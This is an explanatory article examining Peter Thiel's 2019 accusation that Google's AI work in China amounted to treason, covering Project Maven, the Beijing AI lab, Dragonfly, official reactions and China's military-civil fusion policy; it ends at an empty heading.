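# Peter Thiel's 2019 charge that Google's AI work in China was treasonous

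## Google, China and the Pentagon before July 2019

On 14 July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel told the National Conservatism Conference, a political gathering in Washington, that Google had made a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military and not the American one. Google denied the accusation. Two days later President Donald Trump repeated Thiel's remark on Twitter and promised that his administration would "take a look". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) called the remark unsubstantiated.

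Thiel's charge linked Google's business in China to a small contract it held with the Pentagon, though the two appear to have little to do with each other. American defence officials had been contrasting them for about a year before he spoke.

### Google in China

Google opened a censored search site for mainland China, Google.cn, in January 2006. It reasoned that Chinese users would gain more from wider access to information than they lost through censorship. In mid-December 2009 it detected an attack originating in China. The attackers stole intellectual property from Google and targeted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. On 12 January 2010 David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, described the attack in Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) and announced that Google would no longer censor its Chinese results, even if that meant closing the site and perhaps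 its Chinese offices.

In March 2010 Google began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to an uncensored site run from Hong Kong. It said in the same announcement that it intended to keep research and development work and a sales team in China (Google, 2010). Google withdrew its search service but kept its offices open, although people often describe the move as Google "leaving China". The theft also showed that Chinese actors could obtain Google's technology without its consent.

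Eight years later, Google was considering a return to China with Dragonfly, a prototype search app for Android phones. It was designed to comply with Chinese censorship rules by filtering out material on subjects such as human rights, democracy and religion. Press reports said that it would also link searches to users' phone numbers. A leaked internal memo made the project public in August 2018, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about it. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the project as an exploration and acknowledged that more than a hundred people had worked on it at one point.

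Pichai told lawmakers that Google had "effectively ended" Dragonfly, according to *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (Doubleday, 2019). Yet employees reported in March 2019 that work was continuing, and it was not until July 2019, the month of Thiel's speech, that a Google vice president told a Senate committee the company had terminated the project. Dragonfly raised serious questions about censorship and surveillance, but it was not a military project. Critics in Washington nevertheless tended to mention it alongside the project that worried the generals.

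Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, announced the Google AI China Center, a research lab in Beijing, at a developer event in Shanghai on 13 December 2017. She would lead its research with Jia Li, the cloud division's head of AI research and development. In *Opening the Google AI China Center*, Li (2017) wrote that the lab would do basic AI research, and that its staff would publish their own work, sponsor conferences and workshops, and cooperate with Chinese researchers. Her reasons were mostly about talent. She wrote that "the science of AI has no borders" and wanted Google to work with the best people wherever they lived. Chinese authors had contributed 43 percent of the content in the top 100 AI journals in 2015.

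Li gave no headcount. China Daily described a small group of researchers supported by hundreds of Chinese engineers. The engineers seem to have been reported more widely than the small research group, and American coverage soon said the centre was opening with "several hundred China-based engineers". Those engineers probably belonged mostly to Google's existing Chinese operation, since Li wrote that the company's engineering teams there would support the researchers. Google later added a note to her announcement calling the centre "small" and saying that it had disbanded it two years after the launch. That rough date puts the closure around the end of 2019, so the lab was probably still running when Thiel made his charge.

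### Project Maven

In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to have machine learning pick out objects in drone video and flag them for human analysts. The US military's drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Twenty-one analysts working full-time on footage from one sensor system got through about 15 percent of it. The project's uses included targeting, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders for tools to help analysts direct bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

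Google won a contract in September 2017 and kept quiet about it, working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. When journalists revealed the arrangement in March 2018, executives played it down as a $9 million deal. The Intercept found that the company internally expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

About 3,100 employees had signed a letter by April 2018 declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". More than 4,000 later signed, and roughly a dozen people resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the 18-month contract would expire in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

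Google let the contract run to its end and did not promise to refuse other military AI work. Only weeks earlier, its representatives had been handing out pitch sheets at a trade show for special-operations forces. The company then published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* recounts that Google later cited its values when it declined to bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. By early 2019 Google had pulled back from some defence work, including the most prominent AI project the Pentagon had offered it, but was continuing with other work for the department.

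### The accusation before Thiel

Less than four weeks after Greene's announcement, Bob Work linked Google's withdrawal from Maven to its AI work in China. Work had been deputy secretary of defence until July 2017 and had signed the memo that created Maven. At a conference in Washington on 26 June 2018, he called the withdrawal a moral hazard, arguing that analysis of drone video might save American lives as well as take enemy ones. He also said that whatever Google's lab in Beijing worked on was "going to be used by the military". Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) and Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) both report his remarks.

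Work based this claim on military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian and military institutions. He was predicting from how China works in general, and did not point to anything the lab, then about six months old, had done. He also did not accuse Google of intending to help the Chinese military. Breaking Defense summarised his view as that the company assisted it "indirectly and inadvertently".

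On 17 November 2018, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, told a security forum in Halifax, Canada, that sharing intellectual property with the Chinese was "synonymous" with sharing it with their military, according to Task & Purpose. He said he had a hard time with companies that did so and then did not want to work for the American forces. *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge*, published by the 926th Wing, quotes his remarks about Google's employees in particular. He found it "inexplicable" that Americans would compromise to get ahead in China, and his message to the employees was "we're the good guys".

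The accusation reached the Senate on 14 March 2019, in a hearing on the defence budget. The acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan (2019), had complained in his *Written Statement for the Record* that some American companies "voiced ethical qualms" about working with his department, often while continuing to work with China. He named none of them, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, asked which companies he meant. Their exchange takes up fewer than four pages of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture* (2019), but its wording matters because so much later relied on it.

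"I think we're talking about Google and their support to China," Shanahan replied, and about its lack of support for his own department. Hawley took this to mean that Google had refused to work with the Pentagon. Shanahan corrected him, saying "they haven't refused" but had only said that they would not continue on "certain contracts". Asked whether Google's business in China was benefiting America's Chinese competitors, Shanahan answered, "Correct." Pressed to say more, he talked about the Chinese economy but mentioned no Google project. He said that state-owned enterprises accounted for $5 trillion of the economy, that civilian technology reached the military through "a direct pipeline", and that theft of American technology made the process even faster.

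Hawley summed up, again using the word "refusing", and asked whether Google was working in China in a way that "at least indirectly benefits the Chinese government". Shanahan again did not accept that word. Dunford had been nodding, so Hawley asked him to comment. Dunford said he agreed with exactly the point the senator had made, but he said "military" where Hawley had said "government". The transcript shows him starting to say "direct" and correcting himself to "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". A few sentences later, speaking of "industry partners" in general, he said that indirect might not be a full description and that "it's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military."

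Dunford named no product, paper or Chinese partner, and no weapon or military system that had improved because of Google's presence in China. Hawley did not ask for an example, and moved on to how the United States could keep its advantage in AI. ITPro's *Top US general accuses Google of working to ‘directly benefit’ Chinese military* said it was unclear what benefit the general had in mind, and noted that Google had no known contracts with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Dunford may have had classified grounds that he could not give in an open hearing, but he did not say so.

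Even if he was right, benefiting an army is different from working for it. An army can benefit from a company's published research, or from engineers the company trained who later changed jobs, without the company knowing. Working for an army takes an agreement, or at least knowing cooperation. In an interview at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 21 March, Dunford dismissed Google's defence that it did not deal directly with the Chinese military as a distinction without a difference. He argued, as Defense One (2019) reported, that companies doing business in China typically have to accept a Communist Party cell, through which their intellectual property reaches the military. He had not described this mechanism to the Senate, and he still gave no example of it happening at Google. The company's intentions may not matter to someone whose job is to estimate how strong the PLA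 will be in ten years, but they do matter to an accusation of treason.

### From the hearing to the White House

Accounts of the testimony dropped the qualifications within days. Hawley's staff issued a press release that afternoon, Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), with "Direct Benefit" in the headline. They wrote that both witnesses had confirmed that Google was "directly benefitting" the Chinese military, although Shanahan had not said that. The transcript in the release began after his first correction about refusing.

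On Saturday 16 March Trump tweeted, "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U ..." In the rest of the tweet, which Gizmodo Australia (2019) printed, he complained that Google had helped Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election. The claim about China no longer included the qualifier "indirectly", and the claim that Google was not helping the U.S. contradicted the president's acting defence secretary.

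Google answered the same evening. "We are not working with the Chinese military," a spokesperson told Gizmodo (2019). The company added that it was working with the US government, including the Defense Department, on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare. This answered only part of the accusation, because Trump had said "helping" and Google denied "working with". Both statements could have been true. The accusation and the denial would differ in the same way in July.

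Pichai went to Washington on 27 March. He met Dunford at the Pentagon, at Google's request, and also saw Trump, in a meeting that was not on the president's public schedule (Fortune, 2019). Trump was pleased, and tweeted that Pichai had declared himself "totally committed to the U.S. military, not the Chinese Military". He added that they had discussed "political fairness", his usual phrase for his complaint that technology companies favoured his opponents. Dunford's spokesman was less positive, and said the general had shared his concern about intellectual property "being indirectly shared with the Chinese military", according to *Trump discusses China, 'political fairness' with Google CEO* (Beech, Shepardson and Ali, 2019). The Pentagon had made the same qualification, that the sharing was indirect, at the hearing thirteen days earlier.

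Hawley was not satisfied, and wrote to Pichai the next day asking him to explain Google's Chinese work in public. In the letter, printed in *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2019), he combined the Beijing lab, Dragonfly and China's detention of Uyghurs into a single accusation. He also wrote that Dunford had testified that Google's work with Chinese companies "may directly threaten the United States", which goes beyond anything Dunford had told Hawley at the hearing.

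Google was not the only American company open to this criticism. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft all had research centres in China at the time, with projects that included developing AI or training local engineers. Google differed from them because it had let its Maven contract with the Pentagon lapse. Otherwise, critics would have worried about American research in China in general, but probably would not have singled out one company.

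### Thiel's interests

In July, Thiel repeated an accusation that a former deputy defence secretary, the country's top general and the president had already made in milder or vaguer forms. He was also far from neutral.

Thiel made his name as a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and then as a venture capitalist. He invested early in the London AI company DeepMind, so he had some acquaintance with the people behind Google's most ambitious AI research, although Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook, Google's main rival for online advertising, and had sat on its board since 2005.

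Thiel's connection to Palantir bears most closely on the charge. He co-founded the data-analysis company in 2003 and was its chairman in 2019. Palantir sells software to the American military and intelligence agencies, and the US Army chose it to supply a battlefield intelligence system in the same month as the Senate hearing. Such a company stands to gain when a much larger rival for Pentagon work looks unreliable or disloyal.

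Thiel also had political ties to Trump. He was one of the few prominent Silicon Valley figures to back him in 2016, spoke at the Republican convention, gave $1.25 million in support of the campaign and joined the transition team after the election. When Trump took up the treason charge, he called Thiel "a great and brilliant guy who knows this subject better than anyone". Google questioned Thiel's motives. Those motives cannot settle whether he was right, and Work and Dunford, who did not sit on Facebook's board as Thiel did, had already made a milder version of the claim. But his motives are a good reason not to accept the harsher version on his word alone.

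## What Thiel alleged and how Google and Trump responded

### The speech

Thiel gave the opening speech of the National Conservatism Conference on the evening of Sunday 14 July. He wanted Americans to ask of any policy whether it was good for the United States, and on that basis he attacked free trade, elite universities and Silicon Valley, including Google. He said the country should treat the 25 percent tariff on Chinese goods "as a floor and not a ceiling", and he proposed ending Harvard's tax exemption. *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'* (Doherty, 2019), a hostile account in the libertarian magazine Reason, described the programme as using the state to help Thiel's interests and harm his enemies.

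Thiel's criticism of Google focused on DeepMind. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Peter Thiel urges US probe of Google’s ‘seemingly treasonous’ acts* (2019), he argued that people should see the kind of AI DeepMind develops as a potential "military weapon", and that Silicon Valley had been "a lot more dishonest about that" than the nuclear physicists of the 1940s. He also complained that Google was trying to bring its search engine back to China while letting its Pentagon contract lapse.

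He then put three questions to the company, which Axios' *Trump says administration "will take a look" at Peter Thiel's Google allegations* (2019) printed in full:

1. "How many foreign intelligence agencies have infiltrated your Manhattan Project for AI?"
2. Does Google's senior management consider itself "thoroughly infiltrated by Chinese intelligence"?
3. Is that why it has made "the seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military" and not the American one? Thiel suggested how the managers might be reasoning, and called the reasoning bad and short-term: technology that does not leave by the front door "gets stolen out the backdoor anyway".

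He wanted the FBI and the CIA to ask these questions "in a not excessively gentle manner". The audience laughed and clapped at that line, but Doherty heard a hint of violence in it.

Thiel compared DeepMind's work to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which Soviet spies penetrated. He argued that DeepMind was building a weapon, although nobody in Silicon Valley would admit it, and that such a project attracts foreign spies. In his account, Google's managers suspected that Chinese spies were already inside the company, concluded that secrecy was pointless, and so gave the Chinese military what it would otherwise steal.

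The beginning of this argument is much stronger than the end. AI does have military uses, and it would be surprising if foreign intelligence services took no interest in Google. But the step about the managers is a guess about what they were thinking, and nobody reported Thiel citing a manager, a memo or a source for it. The last step is meant to explain why Google was working with the Chinese military, but he had not shown that it was.

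The explanation isn't very good either. A company that expects thieves to take its research might stop spending money on secrecy, or publish the research and take the credit, but it has no obvious reason to start working for the thieves. The claim of infiltration also weakens the charge of treason, since a company full of foreign spies is at least partly a victim.

### What the questions took for granted

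In *Peter Thiel says FBI, CIA should probe Google's 'seemingly treasonous' ties*, Murphy (2019) called the three questions "unsubstantiated, provocative and leading", but some were more unfair than others.

Thiel asked how many agencies had infiltrated the project, which assumed that at least one had. Google could have denied this, but no large company can prove that it employs no foreign agents. Still, infiltration was a reasonable worry. Even Axios' *A few questions for Peter Thiel* (2019), which mocked the speech, accepted that Chinese espionage against American technology companies was a real possibility and that Google's AI work was the most attractive target in Silicon Valley.

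Google could answer the question about senior management with a plain no. Thiel was asking what the managers believed, so a denial would not have told him whether Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the company. He seems to have asked about their belief mainly to suggest a motive for what he alleged next.

The question about treason was the loaded one, because Thiel assumed that Google had decided to work with the Chinese military and asked only why. If Pichai had answered "no", he would have denied the motive but not the decision. Axios parodied the question by asking Thiel, who had once said on the record that he was not a vampire, whether he denied it because he was one.

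Thiel hedged the accusation by phrasing it as a question and using the word "seemingly", which let him spread it without quite making it. The hedges also let him back away from it, which he did the next day.

None of the detailed reports of the speech has Thiel mentioning the Google AI China Center. He may have referred to it in passing, but the reporters who listed his complaints about Google and China wrote about the search engine. This is odd, because the Beijing lab was a more obvious place to look for AI research that might reach the Chinese military. The Federalist's *Peter Thiel Calls For Google To Be Investigated For Treason* (2019), a sympathetic account by a writer who attended, instead claimed that Google helped China with the firewall that restricts its citizens' internet access, which, like the search engine, would not be military work.

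### From Fox News to the White House

On Monday 15 July Thiel appeared on Fox News with Tucker Carlson, who was also a speaker at the conference. When Carlson asked what he would say to Pichai, Thiel repeated his three questions in different words. Fox Business quoted him as asking how many foreign agencies had infiltrated Google, whether the Chinese in particular had done so, and "why are you working with Communist China and not the U.S.?"

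The question no longer mentioned the Chinese military. "Working with Communist China" could cover almost any business in the country, including the research lab and the search prototype, so the charge was much easier to defend. It was also far less serious, since plenty of American companies did business there. Axios' *Thiel's Google charge opens new line of attack on tech* (2019) pointed out that Microsoft ran a censored search engine in China at the time, whereas Google had withdrawn its own in 2010.

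Thiel also gave Carlson a fuller account of Google's motives. In Fox Business' *Google working with China but not US military is 'peculiar'*, he called the front-door theory "one explanation" and added another, that many Google employees were "ideologically super left wing" and thought China better than the United States. He may have been trying to explain both why Google worked in China and why it left Maven. Fear of theft might explain the work in China, but it has nothing to do with leaving Maven, a decision in which employees' politics plainly played a part.

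Thiel's best point in the interview was more modest, and it did not imply that Google had been disloyal. He told Carlson that people in Silicon Valley talked about AI constantly but "almost never talk about its dual-use", meaning that the same technology has civilian and military applications. If AI was real, he said, armies would turn it into weapons, and it mattered who had it (BizPac Review, 2019).

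When Carlson pressed him for evidence, only lightly in Axios's view, Thiel replied that he was "asking questions". He said he expected the FBI to investigate from inside the country and the CIA from outside, and added that officials might already be looking into the matter without having told anyone. A private citizen can fairly ask the authorities to check a suspicion he can't check himself, but he would normally give them a reason for it, particularly after using a word like "treasonous" in public. Axios observed that people who phrase their accusations as questions can spread suspicion "without being accountable".

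"As we have said before, we do not work with the Chinese military," a Google representative told Fox News (*Trump suggests Google could be investigated for 'treason'*, 2019). The company called Thiel's allegations false and declined to elaborate. Its response directly answered what he had said on Sunday, but not his accusation on Monday that Google was working with the Chinese government. Sources inside Google told Axios that people there were not much worried about the merits of the charge and were mostly annoyed with Thiel, whom they already disliked.

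Outside Google the reaction was mixed. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, went on CNBC the same Monday and called Google "not patriotic". He argued that a company working in China has to work for the government, because "everything in China is the government". By this reasoning, having any Chinese engineer or customer would be enough to support the charge, even without a military contract. Axios objected that this made every Chinese citizen a spy, and quoted Robert Spalding, a former White House strategy official, who thought China gained influence more by using the free market to its advantage than by infiltration.

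Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, was also asked about Thiel's remarks that day on Fox Business. "I'm just not sure where he's going with this," he said, according to Axios. Trump took the remarks more seriously the next morning.

Trump tweeted on Tuesday 16 July after Fox & Friends showed parts of the Carlson interview, according to Law&Crime's *Mnuchin Pretty Much Put Trump's Investigation of Google 'Treason' to Rest*. "Billionaire Tech Investor Peter Thiel believes Google should be investigated for treason," Trump wrote, adding that Thiel accused the company of working with the Chinese government. Hong Kong Free Press reproduced the tweet with both statements in quotation marks, followed by the programme's name. The harsher wording therefore probably came from Fox & Friends, and Trump repeated it with his endorsement.

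Trump's version changed Thiel's charge without wildly distorting it. Thiel had used the word "treasonous" and had asked for the FBI, and The Federalist summarised him in the same way. But Trump dropped the word "seemingly" and no longer framed the charge as questions. Thiel had asked agencies to find out why Google behaved as it did, whereas Trump said he wanted them to investigate a named crime. Trump also replaced the Chinese military with the Chinese government, which made the accusation sound graver but the conduct behind it vaguer.

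A reporter raised the subject at a cabinet meeting later that day. According to the White House transcript, Trump spent most of his answer on Thiel, whom he called a friend, "a tremendous contributor" and "maybe the top expert on all of those things". He said he would like to recommend that "various agencies, including perhaps our Attorney General", might take a look, and "we'll see if there's any truth to it". He gave no grounds for the charge other than Thiel's standing. The Justice Department declined to comment when Fox News asked about a possible investigation.

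John Bolton, the national security adviser, focused less on Google. The Washington Examiner's *John Bolton suggests Trump administration could bar Google from working with China* quoted him that Tuesday on technology companies in general, including Apple and Google, which he thought were "so desperate for market share" that they would compromise American safety.

### Mnuchin's answer

The administration looked into Google for about a week, as far as the public could tell. Pichai went to the White House on Monday 22 July for a meeting mostly about China and the economy. Two days later Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that he and Trump "did diligence on this issue" and were "not aware of any areas where Google is working with the Chinese government" in a way that raised concerns. Hendel (2019) reported in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s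 ‘treason’ probe threat* that Pichai had assured both men that Google did "very minimal" work in China, all of it open-source, so anyone could use the results. According to The Daily Beast, Mnuchin also said that the company was still working with the Defense Department.

It counts for something that Trump's own Treasury secretary found nothing to object to, since Trump had been complaining about Google for months and had little reason to protect it. But the only inquiry Mnuchin described was a conversation with Google's chief executive, and the press reported no findings from the FBI, the CIA or anyone else with the means to detect infiltration. Mnuchin was also addressing only whether Google worked with the Chinese government in some worrying way. He did not address Dunford's claim in March that the Chinese military benefited indirectly from Google's work, which open publication would not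 rule out.

Trump did not fully accept the result. "There may or may not be National Security concerns with regard to Google," he tweeted on Friday 26 July. He added that his administration would find any problem, and that he sincerely hoped there was none. By then he had stopped talking about treason. The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019) and Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019) both treat this as contradicting Mnuchin, even though Mnuchin had named Trump as a partner in the review. Gulf Times' *Trump warns Google* noted that the president offered no evidence of a problem.

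There seems to be no public report that any agency formally investigated Thiel's charge, and no prosecution or official finding came to light. Counterintelligence inquiries are often secret, however, so an agency may have looked into it. Official interest in Google continued on other matters. In a letter dated 29 July, the U.S. Senate (2019) asked the company about a smart speaker it had been developing with the Chinese company Huawei. Unlike Thiel's questions, these were about a named product and partner. They covered what Google knew of the security risks and whether it would resume the suspended project if Huawei came off an American trade blacklist.

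By 6 August Trump had returned to an older grievance, Wingrove (2019) reported in *Trump Says He's Watching Google 'Closely' Ahead of Election*. Trump wrote, "We are watching Google very closely!", but he was now angry about alleged bias against him in its search results and a former employee's claim that Google had fired him for his conservative views.

### The op-ed of 1 August

Thiel made his case again, and much better, in the New York Times on 1 August. In *Good for Google, Bad for America*, Thiel (2019) complained that Google had started an AI lab in China while ending an AI contract with the Pentagon, which he called "shocking". The Beijing lab, which reports of the speech had not mentioned, was now central to his argument. He did not mention treason or infiltration, or repeat his claim that Google had decided to work with the Chinese military.

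Thiel argues that AI is a military technology, among other things, and that the research from the AI lab Google opened in China goes to the People's Liberation Army, whatever Google intends. His reason is that in 2017 Xi Jinping wrote "civil-military fusion" into the Communist Party's constitution. Thiel says this "mandates that all research done in China be shared" with the army.

This argument is close to one Bob Work had made a year earlier. It doesn't depend on spies or disloyal managers, and its conclusion follows from its premises, but it depends almost entirely on the claim about sharing. Thiel supported that claim with a remark by Ash Carter, Barack Obama's last defence secretary, that people working in China "don't know whether" their project is for the military. Thiel was asserting a rule without exceptions, which is a stronger claim than Carter's statement of uncertainty. He was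 sure enough of it to write that "no intensive investigation is required", eighteen days after he had called for the FBI and the CIA to investigate.

Thiel also changed his account of Google's motives. He wrote that "naïve" was perhaps the most charitable word for the company's two decisions. He quoted Fei-Fei Li's remark that AI has no borders and asked how Google could use it to justify working in a country that had put a border around the internet. He saw Californian cosmopolitanism as a kind of parochialism, because people in a fortunate enclave had not been curious enough to find out what the Chinese Communist Party said about itself. He extended the criticism to Wall Street, which he thought preferred a weak trade deal and a high Google share price, and to decades of American leaders who had expected trade to make China more liberal.

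In his July speech, Thiel suggested that Google's managers understood the threat so well that they had given up resisting it. His August account, in which they had failed to notice it, doesn't fit well with that. He could have believed that some managers were cynical and others innocent, but he did not say so, and he never withdrew the earlier claim. He may have called the August account "most charitable" so that he could still make the earlier one.

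DeepMind had a smaller role in Thiel's argument. He recalled that its founder, Demis Hassabis, described the company in 2010 as a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Thiel had taken this as a grand figure of speech, but now believed that foreign governments had taken it literally. The phrase, which he put to Google as "your Manhattan Project", predated Google's purchase of DeepMind by four years. Thiel now doubted that DeepMind was clearly any closer to a general AI that could rival humans, and saw the military value in "relatively mundane tasks like computer vision and data analysis", which fairly describes what Maven did. He did not claim that DeepMind's research had gone through the Beijing lab.

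Thiel mostly kept to this milder line afterwards. At the Reagan National Defense Forum, a gathering of defence officials and contractors, he saw a "silver lining" in the Maven dispute because it had shown that AI was a military technology, "or at least it's a dual-use technology". FedScoop's *The ‘silver lining’ in the fallout between Google and Project Maven* reported the speech.

In April 2021, Thiel offered something closer to first-hand evidence. At an event that Fortune (2021) covered, he said he had asked employees in Google's AI division whether China was using their technology in Xinjiang, where it had detained Uyghurs in camps. He said they answered "we don't really know" and warned him not to ask questions. The anecdote is about unnamed people and concerns repression in Xinjiang, not work for the army. If accurate, it supports the charge of wilful ignorance but not of knowing collaboration.

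### The missing disclosure

The New York Times described Thiel at the end of the op-ed as "an entrepreneur and investor". Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* complained that the paper had not told readers about his seat on Facebook's board. Readers made the same complaint in the comments under the piece, and Business Insider reported that journalists did too. One reader wrote that Thiel's interests made him a far less credible critic of Google. Thiel did mention in the op-ed that he had been an early investor in DeepMind, which made him sound like an insider, but the interest that set him against Google was his Facebook board seat.

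The paper should have disclosed Thiel's seat on Facebook's board. Later that month it published a column, *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley* (2019), which called that seat and his chairmanship of Palantir "obvious conflicts of interest".

The omission does not necessarily damage his argument. As a commenter rightly wrote under Slashdot's *NYT Publishes Anti-Google Rant, Doesn't Mention Author Is Facebook Board Member* (2019), "He is not automatically wrong because of who he is." Thiel's interests matter mostly where readers have to take his word. In the speech, he wanted listeners to trust his suspicions about what Google's managers privately believed, so his seat on a rival's board was highly relevant. In the op-ed, he relied mainly on a lab, an abandoned contract and the constitution of the Chinese Communist Party, all of which readers could check.

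## Whether Google's work in China helped the Chinese military

Thiel's charge is right only if Google did AI research in Beijing that the Chinese military could access, the Chinese military gained something from it that it could not have read in a journal, and Google knew about this or wanted it. Google must also have refused to work for the American military. Only the least damaging of these claims are true.

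### The Beijing lab

Google did AI research in Beijing, though apparently not much. When Li announced the lab in December 2017, she had already hired "some top experts" and was advertising for more. She returned to Stanford University the following autumn. TechNode (2018) reported that Jia Li, who led the lab with her, left about two months later. Google confirmed the departure to VentureBeat without giving a reason. The lab had lost both leaders within a year of opening, eight months before Thiel's speech. Google disbanded it around the end of 2019.

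None of the lab's best-known critics named a paper, program or dataset that it produced. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, called Google's research presence in China "fairly limited" in *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a Future of Life Institute podcast recorded soon after Thiel's op-ed. But a small lab can still do important work, and Thiel's main argument did not depend on the lab's size.

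### Military-civil fusion

Thiel's claim that the party constitution "mandates" sharing all research with the PLA is false. The claim matters a lot because if China requires everyone to share all research with the PLA, nobody needs to show that any particular result reached it.

In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Kania and the China analyst Lorand Laskai checked Thiel's claim that the Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires research to be shared with the military. The amended passage lists seven strategies for the party to implement. Military-civil fusion comes last, after strategies such as rural revitalisation and sustainable development, and the passage does not mention sharing research. The party constitution also binds only party members. Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation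 compulsory either, and a law to promote fusion had been on the legislature's agenda since 2012 without passing. Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made much the same mistake as Thiel.

In practice, fusion relies more on money and access than on orders. Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian industry to the armed forces since the early 1980s, because the state-owned companies that dominate arms production are inefficient and cut off from the rest of the economy. Since 2015, state and commercial investors have set up more than 35 funds to support this effort, with planned funding of over $68.5 billion, though some may not spend all they raise. Local governments build industrial parks, universities open defence laboratories, and the army has begun to let private companies bid for more of its contracts.

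Many companies still avoid defence work because civilian work pays better and the licences are hard to get. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, mostly in supporting roles. CNAS reported that companies with foreign investors could not get the licences at all, so a Google subsidiary could hardly have joined the programme formally.

Laskai had described these barriers in *Civil-Military Fusion* before Thiel wrote his op-ed. He observed that many people assume technology passes easily from Chinese companies to the state, when "the opposite is true". The party had set up committees inside Baidu and Tencent, but he did not think this had necessarily made it easy to turn their technology into military power. His view weakens Dunford's argument that a company's intellectual property reaches the army through its party cell. Thiel's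 op-ed linked to Laskai's article. Helen Toner, a colleague of Laskai and Kania at Georgetown University who had studied Chinese AI in Beijing, said on the podcast that Laskai thought Thiel had clearly not read the article.

Kania and Laskai accept, however, that the Chinese state can force a company to hand over technology even without a legal mandate, and that China's security laws impose duties vague enough to cover a great deal. Companies sometimes resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it was slow to comply and then gave them paper printouts, which were harder to use. But a policy that works badly across the economy could still work in a single case that the army cared about.

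Universities are a more likely route to the Chinese military than companies. Several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students or do defence research. Kania told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that Google's current and potential partners included Tsinghua and Fudan, two universities committed to military-civil fusion. She saw "a real risk" that Google's presence could benefit the Chinese military, but no definitive public evidence that it had directly done so. Her assessment seems about right given what an outsider could know at the time.

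Fusion has probably advanced since then. In *Elsa Kania Testimony* (2023), Kania told a congressional commission that fusion was unlikely to become truly seamless but was still "a critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power. Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul go further in an op-ed summarised in CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025), arguing that China is rapidly integrating civilian innovation into its forces. Thiel's description may fit China better now than it did in 2019, although rapid integration is still far from a rule covering all research.

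### How research could reach the PLA

The easiest way for Google's work to reach the PLA was through publication. Li had promised that the lab would publish its work, so anyone, including the PLA and the Pentagon, could read it for free. Anyone can also download open-source software. When Pichai assured Mnuchin that Google's work in China was all open-source, he was in effect saying that Google had no secret projects there and that the PLA could use everything it did. But the PLA could have used the same papers and code if Google had produced them in California, so neither route makes a lab in Beijing worse than one in the United States.

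Researchers learn things on the job that never get into a paper, and they tend to stay near where they trained. The best evidence on this concerns Microsoft, which opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998. In MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), Matt Sheehan followed the four researchers there who wrote the 2015 paper on ResNet, a technique for building neural networks with many more layers. That paper had been the most cited in any academic field over the previous five years.

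All four later left Microsoft. One joined Facebook in California, and another co-founded a self-driving car company in Beijing. The other two went to Megvii, a Chinese company that the US government later blacklisted for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Other alumni of the lab included Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president. An American lab can train people who go on to serve the Chinese state, whether or not the company intends it.

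Sheehan was less sure that closing such a lab would have helped. If Washington had shut Microsoft's Beijing lab in 2012, the ResNet researchers might have moved to the company's headquarters near Seattle, to Baidu, or to a Chinese lab with military ties that would have kept the result secret. Instead, they published immediately, and Google's own AI research benefited from this American work in Beijing when DeepMind used the technique in AlphaGo Zero, its champion Go-playing program.

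Google's lab had about two years to train people, compared with two decades for Microsoft's. Some of the Google lab's staff may have taken their skills to companies that supply the Chinese military, but nobody in the dispute named anyone who had done so.

Joint projects carry the most risk, since a Chinese partner can learn directly from a Google researcher and may have military customers. Kania did not want to stop them all because she thought that would damage American innovation. She wanted red lines against working with partners that belong to the military, such as the National University of Defense Technology. She also conceded that Google researchers had co-written "a couple" of papers with Chinese colleagues on sensitive subjects, "such as target recognition", that were poor choices for collaboration, but she did not name the papers.

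### A paper on moving targets

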